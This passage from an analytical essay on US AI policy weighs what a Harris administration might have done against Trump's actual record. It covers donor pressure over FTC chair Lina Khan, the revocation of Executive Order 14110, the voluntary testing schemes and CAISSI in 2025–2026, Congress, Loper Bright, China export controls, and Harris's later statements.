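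Hoffman may have been right about Khan, but he had an obvious conflict of interest because he was asking a candidate he funded to remove an official who was investigating his business interests. He sat on the board of Microsoft, which Khan's FTC had tried to stop from buying the games company Activision Blizzard. He had also co-founded the AI company Inflection. In March, Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Jacobin's *Billionaire Donor Wants Kamala Harris to Fire the FTC Chair* (2024) pointed out that the FTC was scrutinising that deal as well.

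Senator Elizabeth Warren said Khan was doing an "excellent job". Senator Bernie Sanders accused Hoffman of arrogance and said billionaires should not tell candidates whom to keep. Hoffman replied that he had not pressed Harris to replace Khan, Fortune (2024) reported, but he had just said on national television that he hoped she would.

In September, Fortune (2024) reported that donors had continued to apply pressure in private, repeatedly complaining about Khan on calls with Harris's staff and at fundraisers, and that many on Wall Street wanted both Khan and Gensler gone. The report relied on anonymous "people familiar with the matter", so it is good evidence that donors were complaining, but it doesn't show how Harris's team responded.

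In October Cuban said he would not keep Khan, and argued that breaking up the biggest technology companies could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez promised "an out and out brawl" if anyone went near Khan.

Harris never said publicly whether she would keep Lina Khan as FTC chair. Khan's term ended in September 2024, but the law let her stay until the Senate confirmed a successor, so Harris could have kept her for some time without nominating anyone. Because Harris didn't commit, donors could hope she would replace Khan and progressives could hope she wouldn't. The decision mattered more immediately to AI companies than most of Harris's policy book, because the FTC could already investigate and sue them under existing law.

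### Repeal and its aftermath

Trump kept his promise to revoke Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among dozens of Biden's actions that Trump revoked. The document explains the revocations with complaints about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and gives no reason specific to AI. Trump replaced Khan as FTC chair the same day.

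Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it national policy to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" and to promote "human flourishing", a phrase from the platform. It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and told them to identify anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it.

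In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), Eric Gastfriend of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called this order a "placeholder" until the administration had a strategy. He also said agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump repealed Biden's order. The Commerce Department never finished the reporting rules.

Trump continued to describe the repeal as a rescue of the AI industry. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order he signed in December 2025, he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

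In June 2026, however, he brought back part of the idea. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

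Trump's order goes further than Biden's by asking companies to hand over a model, but it is weaker in that they can refuse, whereas Biden's reporting requirement was mandatory. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, linked the change partly to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the company itself had considered too dangerous to release publicly. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

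The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and treasury secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

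The Commerce Department kept AISI but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months.

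CAISSI may also be moving closer to the White House. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information, a technology news site, that cited an unnamed White House official on plans to move three senior staff there. Critics fear that political appointees will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Outsiders can do little to check, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its test results. Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

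## What analysts expected a Harris administration to do

Harris gave few details during the campaign from which analysts could predict her AI policy. Robertson (2024) wrote in the Politico newsletter *The future if Harris wins* that technology watchers could mostly just "project their own hopes" onto her. Some expected her to continue Biden's policies, some expected firmer regulation, and others thought she would be friendlier to the industry than Biden.

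### Continuity with Biden

Analysts most often expected Harris to continue Biden's AI policies. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, told FedScoop that voters could "anticipate continuity", including on Executive Order 14110. Brookings expected Harris to keep the order, probably extend it, and urge Congress to turn protections for privacy, cybersecurity and human safety into law. She might also have used government purchasing, since agencies can require safeguards from suppliers without a new law. The law firm Mintz (2024) expected her to build on the order and add measures to keep America dominant in AI.

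The British think tank Chatham House published the most detailed forecast, *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), the day before the election. It predicted deadlock in Congress, which would leave AI policy largely with the Commerce Department, whose secretary said it was "not a regulator". It also expected companies to keep their influence. The Department of Homeland Security's 22-member AI board already included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

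The New York Times had similarly written in July that a Harris win could mean a "relatively smooth runway" for AI companies. GigaLaw reproduced the passage in *Under Harris, AI Companies Might Remain Mostly Free of Regulation*.

The best argument for this forecast is that continuity required no decision from Harris. Biden's executive order was in force, AISI was running, and her policy book promised to build on his work. But the forecast is ambiguous because Biden's policy was still changing. In 15 months he had gone from voluntary commitments to a mandatory reporting requirement, and then to a national security strategy for AI. "Continuity" could have meant keeping those policies as they stood or adding to them.

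### The memorandum she would have inherited

Biden issued that strategy, the National Security Memorandum on AI, on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes it as the most comprehensive statement yet of American national security policy on AI. The memorandum runs to nearly 40 pages and mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Biden wanted to keep the United States ahead in building them, get security agencies to adopt them faster, and settle who in government could decide how to use them.

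He gave AISI four main jobs:

- act as the government's main contact for companies on testing
- within 180 days, pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, looking for threats to national security
- within 180 days, issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks
- work with the National Security Agency on rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks

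Both deadlines fell on 22 April 2025, three months into the next presidency. The target of two models was modest, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to give AISI access to their models.

A senior official told CSIS that the memorandum was AISI's "formal charter". It gave the institute a clearer place in government, but the next president could cancel it, and companies could still refuse to take part in the tests. This fits the continuity forecast. AISI would have had more work and status under Harris, but no new power over companies.

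The memorandum also justified safety work as a way to help agencies adopt AI faster. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that officials hesitate to use systems they don't trust. This rationale could have protected AISI's work from critics who thought safety slowed progress, but it could also have made safety work easier to drop whenever it did cause delays.

### The case for firmer regulation

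Transformer wrote in July that Harris's likely nomination was probably good news for people who wanted AI regulation. Its main evidence was her London speech, in which she warned of threats to humanity's existence and asked for legislation. After that speech, she would have found it awkward as president to oppose a serious AI safety bill. But she had never named a bill she supported, and she stayed silent on California's SB 1047 when taking a position would have had a political downside.

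Harris's time as California's attorney general offers some support for this forecast. FedScoop compared the AI commitments with a deal she had made with companies including Apple, Google and Facebook, which agreed to let people read an app's privacy policy before downloading it. But California already had a law requiring online services to post privacy policies, and Harris used it in 2012 to sue Delta Air Lines over its app, though a judge dismissed the case. The AI commitments had no such law behind them. Her experience in California might well have led her to want one, though this is only one example.

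### The case for a friendlier line

On the day Biden withdrew, Axios (2024) predicted that Harris would take "a friendlier tone toward companies" but keep his executive order on AI. David E. Harris, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, told FedScoop not to expect Kamala Harris to take "bold stands" on AI that the big technology companies opposed.

Much of the analysts' evidence concerned her ties to the technology industry. Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Facebook, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had donated to her earlier campaigns. One of her former campaign chiefs lobbied for Google. Her brother-in-law, Tony West, was Uber's chief legal officer and advised her 2024 campaign.

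West drew particular attention because he had talked about AI. According to Robertson, he suggested that a Harris administration would balance safety with America's "global competitiveness" in AI. *Harris Should Contrast Her AI Vision With Trump's* (2024), an opinion article from the law firm Mayer Brown, cites his comments as a sign that this balance was "a top priority". Almost any Biden official could have made the same remark, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion. West was not among the eight people Axios listed who might shape Harris's technology policy. The list included Nelson; Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group; a former Microsoft employee; and a partner at a venture fund.

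Harris's promise of "consistent and transparent rules of the road" is also weak evidence. Companies like predictable rules, but a strict safety law can be as predictable as a lenient one.

A better argument for this forecast is that Harris would have depended on the companies. AISI could test models only if developers agreed, which gave the government a reason to stay on good terms with them. She would also have needed donors for a re-election campaign. Transformer wrote that her ties to the industry had not affected her approach to AI regulation. But as vice president, she never had to sign or veto an AI bill that the industry opposed.

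### What a forecast could show

A forecaster in 2024 could describe where Harris would start and what would limit her, but not how she would respond to surprises. Likewise, anyone who read Trump's platform could have predicted that he would revoke Biden's order, but not that he would set up a voluntary testing scheme in June 2026, after AI models had become much better at cyberattacks. Harris would have faced similar surprises as president. The forecasts are therefore most useful on questions that depended least on her, such as what Congress would pass.

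### Would Congress have passed a law?

According to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI*, Congress had done what Chakravorti called "precious little" about AI, even though members had introduced many more AI bills since ChatGPT's release.

In November 2024 Republicans won the House by 220 seats to 215 and the Senate by 53 to 47. If Harris had won, a few more Democrats would probably have won with her, perhaps enough to take the House. The Senate would have been much harder to win, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate there. A binding AI law would have needed Republican support, and the party's platform had called Biden's far milder executive order on AI "dangerous".

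Some Republicans were open to legislation. Jay Obernolte, who co-chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, said in March 2025 that its work had convinced him Congress could reach a consensus on AI, according to Tech Brew's *Policymakers weigh in on the future of US AI regulation* (2025). Two months later Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which Congress had passed with almost no opposition. The law criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Harris would very likely have signed it too. Congress could realistically have passed a narrow law like this against an obvious harm, but not one requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, at least in her first two years.

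Harris might not have made such a law a priority either. In *Former Vice President Kamala Harris*, an on-stage Fortune interview from October 2025, she said the Biden administration should have dealt with people's immediate needs, such as affordable childcare, paid family leave and home care for the elderly, before passing its infrastructure and semiconductor laws. Her policy book had much the same priorities, so this may not be just hindsight after she lost an election over prices.

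Even continuing Biden's AI policies would have required funding from Congress, because AISI could not grow without it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was a discouraging precedent. Robertson reported that the government had spent $53 billion under the act on subsidies for chipmakers, while the research budget lagged far behind.

### What Harris could have done alone

The Supreme Court had also made it riskier for a president to regulate without Congress. For 40 years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now have to decide for themselves what the law means. They can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress can still pass laws that give agencies discretion.

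The reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 rested on Biden's unusual use of the Defense Production Act. If a company had sued after *Loper Bright*, the government would have needed to persuade a judge that the act really allowed it to demand safety test results from AI developers, whereas a reasonable argument might have been enough before. The government could still have won, because the act gives presidents broad power to collect information from industry. It would have had a much harder time using the act to make companies pass a safety test before releasing a model.

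Most of what analysts expected from a Harris administration that continued Biden's policies did not depend on these legal questions. Harris could have set conditions on the AI that agencies bought, continued AISI's voluntary tests, and told regulators to enforce existing laws against AI companies. She would have had less power over infrastructure. CSIS pointed out that Biden's memorandum told officials only to "coordinate" on faster construction of data centres and power lines, because Congress, states and local governments controlled much of the money and the permits.

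More recent events suggest that a determined administration can go further than analysts assumed in 2024. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, US government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. This happened under Trump and doesn't show whether Harris would have wanted to do the same.

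### Present harms or catastrophic risks

An October 2024 opinion piece gives a former senior policy adviser's view of what Harris cared about most. The blog Global Outlook Report reposted it without a byline. Ami Fields-Meyer, who left Harris's office in spring 2024, had the same job, but that doesn't prove he wrote it.

The author describes a White House meeting in which consumer advocates and labour leaders told Harris about surveillance of factory workers, algorithms that affected access to health care, phone scams using cloned voices, and deepfakes of young women. This was probably the July 2023 meeting for which the White House (2023) published a readout. The author says Harris and Biden then developed an executive order that dealt with these problems. The piece does not mention bioweapons or AI escaping human control.

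The former adviser wanted Harris to win, so the praise in the piece is weak evidence. It calls her "methodical, thorough, and pragmatic", and an anonymous source had told FedScoop in July that she was "thorough and pragmatic". Both descriptions may have come from the same person or the same talking points. The list of harms is more useful, because it shows that an ally trying to present Harris at her best on AI chose to write about workers, patients and scam victims. That choice may partly reflect what the adviser thought voters would care about, but Robertson also noted that Harris stressed the parts on bias and discrimination when she promoted Biden's order.

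Government work on catastrophic risks would probably have continued without much attention from Harris. AISI and the National Security Agency had instructions, with deadlines, to test models for dangerous abilities. Harris would most likely have talked mainly about present harms while specialists worked on the larger dangers. That could have worked well until the two efforts competed for money, or until the specialists found something so alarming that only a president could deal with it.

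### Rivalry with China

Analysts expected the least difference between the candidates on China. Scientific American wrote that whoever won was "almost certain" to keep using export controls on chips. Chatham House expected Harris and Trump to agree on the need for American supremacy in national security, and warned that talk of safety might give way to talk of security as AI became more powerful.

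The memorandum supports that warning. CSIS interpreted most of it as a plan to outcompete China, though it never names the country. In it, Biden told agencies to help bring foreign AI experts to America and made protecting AI companies from spies a counterintelligence priority.

Harris would still have had some basis for cooperating with China. A framework published with the memorandum banned using AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. CSIS thought American officials had probably raised this with China at talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping publicly agreed that humans should control such decisions. In *A Harris presidency Is the only way to stay ahead of AI* (Oman Observer, 2024), the columnist Thomas Friedman wanted her to win because he thought the next president would have to assemble a global coalition to govern AI.

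The forecast that both candidates would use export controls in much the same way now looks wrong. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Harris had attacked him in their debate for letting American chips go to China, so she would have found it hard to make the same deal. Both candidates wanted to beat China, but they could still disagree about whether selling it chips would help.

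### What Harris and her former aides have said since

Harris has become more pessimistic about AI since the election. In March 2025 she told HumanX, an AI conference in Las Vegas, that AI could transform society, and compared it to bringing electricity to rural America. She also warned that poor relations between industry, government and the public could waste the opportunity (Pegoraro, *Kamala Harris Mentions UBI at AI Conference*).

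Her campaign memoir, *107 Days*, came out that September. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) said it was not "a political treatise" and described its chapters as a countdown to election day. Fancy Comma's *Book Review* mentions her belief that AI should serve the public interest, which she had already argued in London. All three forecasts are compatible with that belief, so it does little to help choose between them.

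In the Fortune interview a month later, Harris said she doubted that most AI companies had the motivation to deal with the risks of their products. Congress was too slow, she said, and courts could do little without laws to apply. She put her hope in consumers, who could demand safer products if they understood the risks. This was a big retreat from 2023, when she had asked Congress to act. Relying on consumers is also an unconvincing plan for the worst risks, because a customer choosing a chatbot can't tell whether it would help someone else build a weapon.

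Fields-Meyer criticized the Biden administration's approach in The Contrarian before the 2026 midterm elections. He wrote that he and his colleagues had tried to make AI policy "without a real mandate" from the public, because most people did not yet know enough about AI. His criticism is more persuasive than the praise in the 2024 opinion piece because he is criticizing his own work. It also makes the forecast of firmer regulation less convincing, because Harris would have had little public pressure to help her push a bill through a divided Congress.

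By October 2026 Harris was asking for much more. At a think tank in Seoul, she described cyberattacks, weapons that use AI and the loss of human control over AI as existential dangers (The Straits Times, *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation*, 2026). She had not mentioned loss of control in her London speech. She said "the window is shutting" for safeguards and urged the United States to work with China on international rules.

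She has also proposed a new federal body to oversee the development and testing of AI, and a treaty with China and other countries covering dangerous uses of AI and the speed of its development, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026), a radio station's summary of reporting by The Next Web. Both ideas go well beyond anything she proposed in 2024, but she made them after two more years of rapid progress in AI, so they are poor evidence of what she would have done in 2025. They may be better evidence of what she would do in future, though when asked in Seoul whether she would run for president in 2028, she said she hadn't decided.
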